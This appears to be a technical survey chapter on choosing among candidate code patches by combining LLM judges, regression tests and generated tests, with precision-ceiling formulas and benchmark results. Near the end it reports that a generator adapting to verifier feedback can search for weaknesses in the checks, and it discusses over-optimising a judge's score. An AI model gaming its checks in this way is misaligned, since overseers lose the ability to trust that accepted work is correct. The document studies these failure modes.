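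s_k = (judge's score of k) + (test score of k) if k is among the judge's top n, and s_k = −∞ otherwise.

Take five invented candidates, with n = 4 and a script of ten generated tests.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Regression tests | Generated tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.95 | breaks one | 5 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.92 | passes all | 6 | 6.92 |
| B | 0.85 | passes all | 8 | 8.85 |
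| C | 0.80 | passes all | 8 | 8.80 |
| D | 0.40 | passes all | 9 | discarded |

Selecting by judge score alone would pick E, which breaks something that used to work, while selecting by tests alone would pick D, which passes the most. The hybrid rule drops D in the first step because four candidates have higher judge scores. E loses its test points in the second step. Of the remaining candidates, A, B and C, the rule selects B, which ties with C on tests but has a slightly higher judge score.

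The judge score is therefore used twice, first to select the finalists and then to break ties between them. Two judge scores can differ by at most 1, and test scores differ by whole numbers, so one extra test passed outweighs any difference in judge scores below 1. B ranks above A because it passes two more tests, even though A's judge score is 0.07 higher. The formula adds the two scores, but in effect it sorts the finalists by tests passed and then by judge score. Only the order of the judge scores matters, as when a judge is used alone.

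The value of n sets the balance between the judge's scores and the tests. If n is 1, the judge's score alone determines the choice. If n equals the number of candidates, the judge's score eliminates none of them and only breaks ties. A small n also saves computing time, since the system runs the tests only on the finalists.

The order of the steps also matters. If the regression check came first in the example, it would remove E, and D would become the fourth finalist and win with 9.40. Jain and colleagues put the gate first so that at least one finalist always keeps its test points. If the whole pool set the regression standard before the gate was applied, the best performers on regression tests might all fall outside the judge's top n, and every finalist would score 0 on tests.

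### What each part contributed

With 26 candidates, the full rule solved 51.0% of the tasks. Jain and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Selection rule | Selected success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 34.4% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Judge with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Full rule, with tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Full rule without the gate | 49.8% |
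| Full rule | 51.0% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement over tests alone came from breaking ties. When the judge was used only to break ties, without the gate, success rose from 43.7% to 49.8%. This fits the diagnosis that the tests rarely distinguish between patches, since such tests produce many ties. The gate added another 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500, and chance could account for much of that gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that the gate helps because it stops toxic tests from promoting patches with low judge scores.

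Regression tests, which already exist in the repository, accounted for more than half of the improvement over the judge alone. The generated tests added the remaining 3.6 points. Their quality mattered, since the rule scored 2.2 points lower with tests from Agentless than with tests from the trained test writer. Agentless is an earlier system that follows a fixed sequence of steps and writes its reproduction tests without first exploring the repository or running anything.

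At the sizes Jain and colleagues tried, more tests were also a better use of money than more patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised success from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 patches and running the test writer five more times raised it to 49.3%, and a test-writing run usually costs less than an attempt at the whole task. The two results again differ by only four or five tasks.

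The full rule achieved about 55% of the possible gain, against about 30% for either score alone. On 67 tasks, it still submitted a wrong patch even though at least one of the 26 patches was correct. This can happen at any step of the rule: the judge may rank every correct patch below the top n, a wrong finalist may pass more tests than any correct one, or the judge may break a tie in favor of a wrong patch.

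### DeepSWE

*DeepSWE* (2025) applied the same hybrid selection to a stronger agent. Together AI and Agentica, a research project on training agents, trained the agent from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. They excluded tasks from the repositories that SWE-bench Verified uses.

A single attempt by DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 16 runs. Hybrid selection raised this to 57.9% with eight candidates and only slightly further, to 59.0%, with 16. Coverage with 16 candidates was 71.0%, so selection achieved 58% of the possible gain, close to the figure for the original agent. Selecting by tests alone or by the judge alone could also add ten points or more, but combining them did clearly better.

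The result shows that the rule also works for an agent trained in a different way, but it is not an independent replication. The R2E-Gym paper's first two authors, Jain and Singh, also trained the verifiers for DeepSWE, and both projects measured success on the same benchmark.

### Weighing the scores against each other

Combining the same scores in other ways can lead to a different choice of candidate. The table shows the results of several such methods for the five invented candidates.

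| Rule | Candidate submitted |
|---|---|
| Highest judge score | E |
| Most generated tests passed | D |
| Drop patches that break regression tests, then take the highest judge score | A |
| Hybrid rule with n = 4 | B |
| Hybrid rule without the gate | D |
| Keep the three that pass the most generated tests, then take the highest judge score | B |
| Drop patches that break regression tests, then average the judge's score and the share of generated tests passed | B |

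The last rule is a weighted sum with equal weights. In general, such a sum is

w × (judge's score) + (1 − w) × (share of generated tests passed),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Once E is out, D wins if w is below about 0.18, B wins between 0.18 and 0.74, and A wins above that. A developer has to choose w somehow, ideally by trying different values on tasks with known answers. The right value may change with the agent, the test writer or the judge. The hybrid rule also has a setting, n, but it doesn't require the two scores to share a scale.

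Probability theory gives a principled way to set the weights. Suppose that the judge is calibrated, so that a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that the patch is correct. Suppose also that correct patches pass a typical generated test 90% of the time and wrong patches pass it 80% of the time. If patch X passes this test and patch Y fails it, the test multiplies X's odds relative to Y's by

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.25.

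Raising the judge's score from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. Passing one more weak test like this multiplies the odds by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so a weighted sum of log-odds is the natural way to combine the scores.

In the example, this calculation picks B. D passes one more test than B, which multiplies D's odds by 2.25, but the judge's scores make B's odds 8.5 times D's. The judge's scores make A's odds about twice B's, but A passes two fewer tests, which divides its odds by about five. The hybrid rule is cruder but also picks B. It ignores small differences in the judge's score, and its gate stops a candidate with a very low score from winning because of a single test.

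If the tests were better, so that wrong patches passed only 30% of the time and correct ones 95% of the time, one extra pass would multiply the odds by 44. D would then be the best choice despite its low score from the judge, and the gate would have discarded it. Whether a gate helps therefore depends on how good the tests are compared with the judge, and the 1.2-point benefit in the R2E-Gym experiment was measured in a setting where most tests were poor.

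The calculation treats each test and the judge as independent sources of evidence. In practice their errors are correlated, so adding up the evidence overstates confidence in patches that several checks accept for the same bad reason.

### Filtering with tests before a judge ranks

The simplest combination uses tests to remove candidates, then has the judge choose among the rest. Anthropic used this method for the "high compute" results in *Introducing Claude 4* and again for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares the filtering step to the one in Agentless and says the method uses no information from hidden tests.

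| Model | Single attempt | With selection | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

Anthropic doesn't report how much of each gain came from the filter and how much from the scoring model. The nearest published comparison is the version of the R2E-Gym rule that used only regression tests, where adding the filter improved on the judge alone by 4.5 points. That judge was small and the agent was much weaker than Anthropic's, so the split at Anthropic may have been quite different.

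A few months before the Claude 4 announcement, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported results from a learned scoring model used without tests, because answers to science questions can't be executed. On GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% with computing equivalent to 256 samples per question. The scoring model kept improving the results beyond the point where majority voting stopped helping. Anthropic's later method for code uses a repository's regression tests before the scoring model.

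In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) studied filtering mainly as a way to save time. Running a full test suite on hundreds of candidates is slow, so they first used a quick check to remove some programs and then had a judge rank the rest. They call this staged verification. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote 128 programs for each problem, and the researchers estimated how often a rule would succeed when choosing among 64 of them. The table shows results for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters.

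| How the program was chosen | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs checked per second (CodeContests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% | 64,778 |
| Judge alone | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then judge | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |

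On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, ten tests nearly tripled the judge's success rate, and a single test raised it to 16.9%. The whole procedure was about 22 times faster than running every test, on hardware that cost roughly the same to rent. Filters that only looked for syntax errors or suspicious style did little because they removed fewer than 3% of the programs.

The judge contributed much less than the filter. After ten tests removed the obvious failures, choosing a program with the judge instead of taking the most common one added 0.9 points on CodeContests and 0.5 on MBPP, but lowered the score on HumanEval by 2.4 points. The judge was trained on CodeContests and mathematical word problems, so HumanEval was less similar to its training data.

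Orlanski and colleagues also found that the programs the filter removed for syntax errors had an average rank of 97 out of 128 in the judge's ordering, so removing them changed little at the top. Programs that failed tests had an average rank of 65, and some were near the top. Many of these had bugs that barely alter a program's text. In Python, "/" gives a decimal result and "//" a whole number, so one missing character can break a program that otherwise looks right. Removing items from a list while looping over it was 22 times as common among the programs the judge overrated as among correct ones. The judge's input is almost the same with or without such a bug, but running the program once often exposes it.

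These figures favor the filter in one respect, because the ten tests came from the same suite that the researchers used to decide which programs were correct. A correct program could therefore never fail them, and no test could be toxic. Generated tests don't guarantee this, so a strict filter can discard the only correct patch. That is a reason to count passes, as the hybrid rule does, instead of requiring a perfect record. Regression tests fall between the two, because a good fix occasionally has to break one.

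Here ten tests took less time than the judge, so it made sense to run them first. For patches to real repositories, running the tests takes far longer than running a judge such as R4P, so filtering with the judge first saves more time, as long as it seldom discards the correct patch.

### CodeMonkeys and a judge that can run code

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order of the R2E-Gym rule and gave the final decision to a model that could write more tests. The Stanford group behind the 2024 repeated-sampling study built the system to turn high coverage into a high success rate for the selected solutions. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for nearly everything except finding the relevant files.

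For every issue, the system made ten independent attempts. Each attempt produced a patch and a test script, and the model could revise both for up to eight rounds. It ran the script on the code with and without the patch, so it could check that the script failed before the fix and passed afterwards. Selection then had two stages:

1. Run all ten scripts on all ten patches and keep the three patches that pass the most. If patches are level, prefer the shorter one.
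2. Start a new run in which the model reads the issue and the three patches, writes a test to tell them apart, and sees what that test prints for each patch and for the unpatched code. The model can then write another test or choose a patch.

Each script comes from the same attempt as one of the patches, so a patch will usually pass its own script, and that pass is weak evidence that the patch is correct. The useful votes come from the other nine attempts' scripts. As with CodeT, however, if several attempts misread the task in the same way, a patch based on that misreading can still win the vote.

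On SWE-bench Verified, choosing randomly among the ten patches would have solved 45.8% of the tasks, and coverage was 69.8%. The two-stage selection solved 57.4%, which is 48% of the possible gain over random choice. The whole run cost about $2,300 for all 500 tasks. Writing the patches accounted for about 60% of that, and selection cost about $132, or less than 6%.

Ehrlich and colleagues compared four ways of selecting a patch. A model that read all ten patches and chose one did better than chance but worse than counting test passes. The same model did better than counting when the tests had first narrowed the ten patches to three. It did best when it could also write and run new tests in the final stage. As in the R2E-Gym results, tests and a judge together did better than either alone, even though CodeMonkeys used the tests to filter patches and the judge to make the final choice.

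The final stage also addresses the main weakness that Jain and colleagues found in generated tests. A test written before anyone has compared the patches may not exercise the behaviour on which they differ. A model given three patches can write a test for that behaviour, much as Agentic Verifier does for competition problems, but it must still determine which output is correct.

CodeMonkeys did not use the repositories' own regression tests. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that Agentless and Google's Gemini team did, and they name using them as a possible improvement. The regression tests' contribution to the R2E-Gym rule suggests that omitting them hurt CodeMonkeys' results, though Ehrlich and colleagues did not measure the effect.

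They also tried the final stage on patches from different systems. The pool held five patches per task: the one CodeMonkeys had chosen and one from each of the four leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in January 2025. Coverage rose to 80.8%. Selection solved 66.2% of the tasks, more than the 62.8% of the best single entry. But a random choice from this pool would have solved 60.9%, so selection achieved only 27% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 48% on CodeMonkeys' own patches. Because there were only five patches, the researchers skipped the test vote and passed all of them to the final stage. Each patch was also a strong system's final submission, so the wrong ones may have been harder to spot.

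Finalists can be compared over several rounds. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* describes a method called RTV that summarises each trajectory, compares trajectories in small groups, and advances the winners to the next round, so the verifier never has to judge the whole pool at once.

A system can also combine the two kinds of evidence before any attempt is finished. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (2025) uses reward models and execution checks to guide a search at important points in development, so extra computing goes to intermediate decisions as well as to the choice between finished patches. Its 32-billion-parameter model solved 46% of SWE-bench Verified, but the model was also trained on new data, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the search alone.

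## How wrong programs that pass the checks cap success

With 26 candidates per task, the hybrid rule in the R2E-Gym experiment selected a wrong patch on 67 tasks where a correct one was available. More candidates would not necessarily have helped, because they would include both correct programs and wrong ones that pass the same checks, and the ratio between the two limits how often selection can succeed.

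### The success formula

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this limit for a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate. The selector picks at random among the accepted candidates, and if there are none, the task counts as a failure. Three probabilities describe the task:

- p is the probability that a candidate is correct.
- t is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate (the true-positive rate).
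- f is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate (the false-positive rate).

A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The verifier accepts a candidate of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p), so it rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, the submitted candidate is correct with probability a/s, because the selector has no further information about which accepted candidates are right. Therefore

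selected success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so selected success approaches the precision ceiling a/s, which is the share of correct candidates among those the verifier accepts.

The table uses a verifier that accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Candidates | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Selected success, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Selected success, p = 0.05 |
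|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 19% | 15% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 79% | 96% | 32% |

On the harder task, 64 candidates almost always include a correct program, but the system submits a correct one only 32% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are correct and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong.

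The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

This verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, whatever the task. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, or about 79% correct, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 9 to 19, or about 32%. Raising the ceiling on the harder task to 90% would require t/f = 171. With t still at 0.9, the verifier could accept only about one wrong program in 190.

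False positives matter less when N is small. Iyengar proves that they reduce the chance of selecting a correct program by at most N × f, compared with a verifier with the same t that accepts no wrong programs. If one in 1,000 wrong programs passes the tests, false positives reduce that chance by at most one percentage point with ten candidates.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling by treating selection as turning one probability distribution into another. If a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, with no limit on how far it may depart from the generator's distribution, its failure rate is (1 − p) × (1 − p(t − f)/s). The difference t − f is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a yes-or-no test separates two groups. For the harder task in the table, the formula gives a failure rate of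 68%, which matches the 32% ceiling on success.

### Adding a second check

Suppose the system adds a judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, and submits only programs that pass both the tests and the judge. If the tests and the judge err independently, both accept a correct program with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The ceiling on the harder task then rises from 32% to 68%.

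The judge may instead tend to accept the same wrong programs as the tests. The table shows how the ceiling changes with this overlap if the judge's mistakes on correct programs are still independent of the tests' mistakes.

| Share of wrong programs passing the tests that the judge also accepts | Wrong programs passing both checks | Ceiling at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 2% | 68% |
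| 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 90% | 9% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the judge makes the system slightly worse than using the tests alone. It removes a tenth of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones that passed the tests. The judge has the same overall accuracy in every row, so testing it on an ordinary mix of programs would not reveal the problem. A developer needs to know how it performs on programs that have already passed the tests, because it raises the ceiling only if it accepts a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones.

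With coding agents, the visible tests and the judge are likely to accept some of the same wrong patches. A judge that relies on the agent's own comments may accept a patch largely because the agent saw it pass those tests.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the calculation to a candidate that must pass k checks in a row. Some mistakes pass this kind of check more easily than others. The first checks remove the obvious mistakes, so the mistakes that reach later checks are mostly hard to detect, and those checks remove fewer of them. In Han's example, half of the candidates are correct, and each check accepts all correct candidates and an average of 30% of wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3.

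| Number of checks | Correct share of accepted candidates, independent errors | Correct share of accepted candidates, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, the failure rate is about 20 times what it would be if the checks failed independently. If some wrong programs pass every possible check, adding checks can't remove them. When p is 0.05 and 2% of wrong programs are like this, the success rate can't exceed 72%, even if the checks never reject a correct program. Real checks do reject some correct programs, and Han shows that a long chain of checks can do harm by removing correct programs faster than wrong ones that look correct.

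Han tested this theory only on synthetic data, so the size of the correlation for code is still unknown. Work by Tsui, which Han cites, suggests it can be large. On average, 14 open models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, though they caught the same errors when these came from another source. Han therefore recommends adding checks that use a different model family or a different kind of evidence, such as running the code, rather than more checks of the same kind.

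### When the highest score wins

Most of the systems described so far submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of picking at random among the accepted ones. Iyengar's formula for this case has a different limit. As N grows, the highest score in the pool approaches the top of the judge's range, and selected success approaches the share of candidates scoring at the top that are correct.

Suppose a judge gives its maximum score to 2% of candidates, and 60% of those are correct. The chance that at least one candidate gets the maximum score is 73% with 64 candidates and over 99% with 256. As N grows, the success rate therefore approaches 60%, regardless of how the judge ranks the other 98% of candidates. If candidates just below the maximum are correct more often than those with the maximum score, increasing N can lower the success rate.

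*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this limit with the ROC curve, which plots t against f as the threshold for accepting a candidate changes. The area under this curve is the AUC. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin, where the slope measures how much more often correct candidates get a top score than wrong ones do. This slope replaces t/f in the odds formula above. Sampling until a candidate clears a threshold leads to the same limit as the threshold rises, and under mild assumptions it does better than best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

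With few candidates, success depends mostly on the other end of the curve, where the threshold is loose and the judge only has to reject the worst candidates. We therefore can't predict how well a judge will work at large N from good results at small N. Dorner and colleagues prove that two judges can give identical results up to any chosen budget, after which one stops improving and the other eventually reaches 100%. They saw a milder version in an experiment on a grade-school mathematics question, where several verifiers gave similar results with few samples but diverged with more. Their experiments covered only mathematics, but the proof applies to any task with right and wrong answers.

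The highest-scoring candidate can be better or worse than the average accepted one. Iyengar compared the two selection rules on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, using scores from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect judges. On the mathematics set MATH-500, submitting the highest-scoring answer succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking at random among answers that an LLM judge accepted. On GPQA's science questions, submitting the highest-scoring answer succeeded only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

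### The measurements of 2024

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first described and measured this limit for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They studied systems that generate programs until one passes the tests. These systems have the same precision ceiling as random choice among accepted candidates. They argued that if a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs, no amount of sampling will let the weak model catch up.

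The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, each of which has an extended version with many more tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+). The original tests served as the verifier and the extended tests as the standard for correctness, so a false positive was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One such program was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests because they used only integers.

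The researchers used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. Weaker models had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their programs that passed the original tests were correct. For several of them, the ceiling on success was below GPT-4o's success rate with a single attempt. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The link between weaker models and lower precision was stronger on problems where fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, which made up nearly half of the HumanEval problems and 40% of the MBPP ones.

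Under the success formula, a false positive counts the same as submitting nothing, so more candidates can never lower expected success. In practice, a bug that passes the tests may reach users. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, gave each false positive a penalty, and scored 0 when no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even ignoring the expense of generating attempts. In many of the other cases, it was below 10.

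This happens because the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model with only two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group with an 87% success rate and 42% in a hard group with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply for each attempt, given that the tests rejected all earlier ones.

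| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt has a negative expected value.

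The best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose more slowly with the number of attempts, which made many more attempts worthwhile when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their verifier was also unusually favourable because it used human-written tests, which rarely reject a correct program on these problems, whereas model-written tests can.

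### Stronger models and their false positives

Iyengar repeated the measurement with 17 models on HumanEval, using the same data. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, 1.5% passed the tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Ranking the models by this false-positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by single-attempt success (rank correlation 0.97). Ten models on MBPP gave nearly the same result, and three models on CodeContests had the same ordering.

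This is compatible with the finding that stronger models have higher precision, because the two papers divide by different totals. Iyengar's rate is the share of *wrong* programs that pass, while precision is the share of *passing* programs that are correct, so precision also depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with.

Under the success formula, the false-positive rate and precision can rise together. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With the measured false-positive rates, the formula gives a precision of about 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs pass about 20 times as often, but its odds of being right are 81 times as high. The success rates are invented, and the calculation ignores differences between problems, but it shows how large an increase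 in the false-positive rate a better model can offset.

The rate is probably higher because a strong model's wrong programs usually still handle the ordinary cases that short test suites cover. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern outside programming. They had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. When the answers came from a stronger model, judges rejected far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted slightly more of the correct ones.

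A weak model can gain more than a strong one from the same judge because its mistakes are easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues found that filtering with GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. This is consistent with the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe, which prevents a weak model from catching up only when its precision is too low.

Adjusting a reward model's threshold can compensate for some of this change in the generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 still accepted more wrong answers from the 70B model. The reward models had mostly scored the stronger model's answers higher, whether they were right or wrong. A test suite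 has no threshold to adjust, so lowering its false-positive rate requires better tests.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that candidates for the same task are independent. Separate runs at the same temperature are nearly independent, but the checks can make their results dependent. If every candidate is run against the same generated tests, a single wrong test can reject all the correct programs. Iyengar does not model this dependence and warns that it may distort forecasts at large N.

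Because p, t and f vary between tasks, using their averages in the formula can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose p is 0.05 and t is 0.9 on every task. If f is 0.1 everywhere, the ceiling is 32%. Now suppose the tests accept every wrong program on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. The average of f is still 0.1, but the ceiling is 100% on nine tasks out of ten and about 5% on the others, for an average of 90%.

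Public tests on CodeContests are closer to the second case. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found that these tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but a large share of the wrong programs on a few. Improving the tests on those few problems would raise the ceiling more than slightly improving the tests on every problem.

A judge's error rates also depend on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise correct answers more reliably on easy problems, while their ability to reject wrong ones shows no clear trend with difficulty. Iyengar found that a patch judge was more lenient on easier issues in SWE-bench Verified. Using separate error rates for each issue cut the average forecast error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

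Iyengar also compared the formula's forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a power law to the success rates seen so far. Both methods used a small number of labelled candidates per task to predict success with more candidates.

| Setting | Largest N | Error of the formula (points) | Error of the power law (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
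| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, highest judge score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The formula was more accurate when the verifier accepted or rejected candidates than when it selected the top-scoring one. Top-score selection depends on the few candidates with the highest scores, and a small sample contains few of those. The SWE-bench data also included at most 16 held-out runs per issue, so the formula's predictions for hundreds of runs by one coding agent remain untested.

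In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier's role more directly. They gave Qwen3-8B hard problems from LiveCodeBench and filtered its programs with verifiers of different strengths, including artificial ones set to reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. More samples helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong programs, as the formula predicts.

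### Setting the threshold for the number of candidates

A strict threshold raises precision but rejects more correct candidates. This tradeoff is more worthwhile when N is large, because a larger pool is more likely to contain another correct candidate that passes. The table applies the success formula to a task with p = 0.3. The lenient threshold accepts 95% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones, and the strict threshold accepts 60% and 5%.

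| Candidates | No verifier | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 52% |
| 16 | 30% | 50% | 82% |

Iyengar found the same pattern in real patches, using the agent runs and judge scores that the R2E-Gym researchers released. With one patch per issue, success fell from 32.5% to 25.1% when patches were submitted only if the judge scored them at least 0.5. The judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches, and there was no second patch to submit instead. A system that must submit something could avoid this loss by submitting the best of the rejected patches.

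Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that chooses such settings using a pilot, a small set of tasks for which the developer already knows which candidates are correct. SPLIT estimates how p, t and f vary across tasks, uses the formula to predict the success of each option, and picks the best. On SWE-bench Verified, it used no verifier for one candidate, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On new issues, averaged over different values of N, its choices were 0.33 points below the best possible threshold, compared with 2.6 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.6 points for no verifier. With at least two patches, submitting the one with the highest score still beat every threshold.

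The planner can also choose which model generates answers and how often to use a judge. In each allocation problem Iyengar tried, at least one version of the planner came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

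The pilot's tasks and models have to resemble those the system will use. When Iyengar used only the oldest SWE-bench agents for the pilot, forecasts for newer ones were much too low. A software team could build a pilot from bugs it has already fixed, since it has the tests that came with those fixes.

If the selector picks at random among accepted candidates, the planner can also save some of the budget by stopping at the first one, because later candidates don't raise the expected precision. In simulations based on CodeContests, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget and left success about the same. Spending the savings on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point.

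### Asking the judge again

A developer can also ask a judge several times and take the majority verdict. Like a vote over many generated tests, this removes random mistakes but makes any mistake the judge makes more than half the time even more frequent. Iyengar shows that repeated judging lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

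In one of his examples, 40% of candidates are correct. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong candidates, 60% are deceptive, and each call accepts them with probability 0.75. It accepts the other 40% with probability 0.05. A single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates on average, but a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%, because it nearly always accepts the deceptive ones. Majority voting therefore lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If each call instead accepted every correct candidate with probability 0.6, a majority vote over many calls would accept nearly all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to 53%.

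Real judges produced both kinds of result. Iyengar used verdicts from eight LLM judges, picked one at random for each call, and compared a single call with the majority vote of nine calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | 5% higher | 25% lower |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | 3% higher | 7% higher |
| Average ceiling, one call and nine calls | 72% and 72% | 57% and 64% |
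| Change in selected success, 64 candidates | close to zero | 4.8 points higher |

On MATH-500, a third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote could not catch them. Using different models as judges was not enough to make their mistakes independent. These results are for mathematics and science questions, and how often judges share mistakes could be different for patches. A developer can measure this by collecting several verdicts on each candidate in a labelled pilot.

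### Improving the candidates, and checking them repeatedly

The ceiling also rises if the generating model becomes more likely to solve the task. *Test-Time Self-Play* was mainly designed to achieve this without a good verifier. The system writes practice problems related to the target, along with reference solutions, and trains the model on them before it attempts the target. With no verifier, this raised the average success rate on the hard LiveCodeBench problems by 35 percentage points. The training gave almost no improvement on problems that the model originally solved in at most 10% of attempts, where the precision ceiling is usually lowest. The method also requires a separate training run for every problem.

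All of these calculations assume that the verifier's earlier verdicts don't influence later candidates. This assumption fails when an agent reads the test results and revises its program. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a verifier that is reliable on separate candidates can accumulate false acceptances when a generator keeps adapting to its feedback, because the generator can search for weaknesses in the checks. The paper proposes a statistical rule for when to stop such a loop. The rule keeps the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong below a limit the developer sets, such as 10%.

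## Why selecting harder on a judge's score can stop helping

Drawing more candidates can lower the success rate of a system that submits the one with the highest score. This is one form of over-optimisation, in which the submitted candidate's score keeps rising with N while its true quality stalls or falls. The argument for expecting it has four steps:

1. A judge's score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, and the error varies between candidates.
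2. The candidate with the highest score is therefore more likely than the others to be overrated.
3. A larger pool contains larger overratings.
4. If the highest scores come mostly from error, the submitted candidate gets worse as N grows.

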